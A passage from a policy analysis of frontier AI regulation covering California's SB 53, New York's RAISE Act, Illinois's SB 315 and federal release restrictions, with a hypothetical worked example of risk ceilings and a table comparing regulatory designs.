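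SB 53 limits comparison in one useful way. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a library book, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information was already available.

New York's legislature came closer to an absolute limit in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

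Illinois's SB 315 is another law based on published frameworks. Such a law allows a competitor clause unless it specifically excludes one. As for absolute limits, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that no existing law, in these three states or elsewhere, requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks.

#### The federal government

Congress had still passed no frontier AI law by December 2026, but that June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes this as licensing in all but name and complains that the administration has not stated its criteria. Unless it publishes them, developers cannot design safeguards to meet them, and the public cannot tell whether a restriction reflects danger or politics.

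### Whether a ceiling binds only the careful

The usual objection to strict ceilings is that the companies most likely to obey them need them least. If Alder alone adopted the 2% ceiling, it would have to withdraw its model and would lose its customers to its rival, while the yearly chance of an attack would fall only from 4.2% to 4%.

A law could apply the same ceiling to both companies. The rival's model would fail too, and with both models off the market the chance would drop to 1.5%. Alder would give up the same product as it would by applying the ceiling alone, but the law would lower the chance by 2.7 percentage points instead of 0.2.

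The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer a legal ceiling, but it does little to justify having none. It is also much weaker for precautions that put a company at little disadvantage than for long delays. A company can promise unconditionally to keep a good filter, for example, because it loses little if its rivals go without. Anthropic's 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone, may roughly indicate how much restraint a leading company thinks it can take on alone.

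Companies may also break their own safety limits. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that companies seem to set aside their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. This is one group's judgment, but it is a reason to want a law even where every company has made good commitments.

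Laws also don't cover every developer. ARI's blueprint would cover only companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that caught up with a cheaper model would not be covered until the regulator revised the threshold. An American law also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing model weights that Americans can download.

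Governments could repeat the companies' mistake, each weakening its rules because another country's are weaker. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence for this reason. It adds that developers bound by the same credible rules would no longer have to protect their weights from one another as they would from a hostile state, so each would spend less to meet the ceiling.

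Most of these designs work better together. An expiry date achieves little if Alder decides its own renewal, and a ceiling achieves little if nobody checks Alder's estimate of its risk. The table shows what each design would do if a company or regulator applied it honestly.

| Design | Falling standards | Ignored restraint | Unacceptable absolute risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | Stops the fall at the ceiling | Answers it only if law binds every developer | Answers it, if the ceiling is low enough and someone can measure the risk |
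| Comparison with the strongest rival | Answers it, except that the leader has nobody to match | Does not answer it | Does not answer it if the leader is also unsafe |
| Absolute risk published beside marginal risk | Makes a gradual fall easier to see | Helps if the report includes the risk when all hold back | Reveals the problem but does not limit the risk |
| Outside checks on claims about rivals | Prevents falls caused by mistakes or false claims | Could later help to verify an agreement | Does not answer it alone |
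| Expiry date on lowered safeguards | Makes a fall temporary, unless the rival's model is open-weight | Creates regular occasions to reconsider | Shortens the exposure |
| Duty to seek regulation | Helps only if a law follows | Answers it most directly, if the effort is sincere | Helps only if a law follows |
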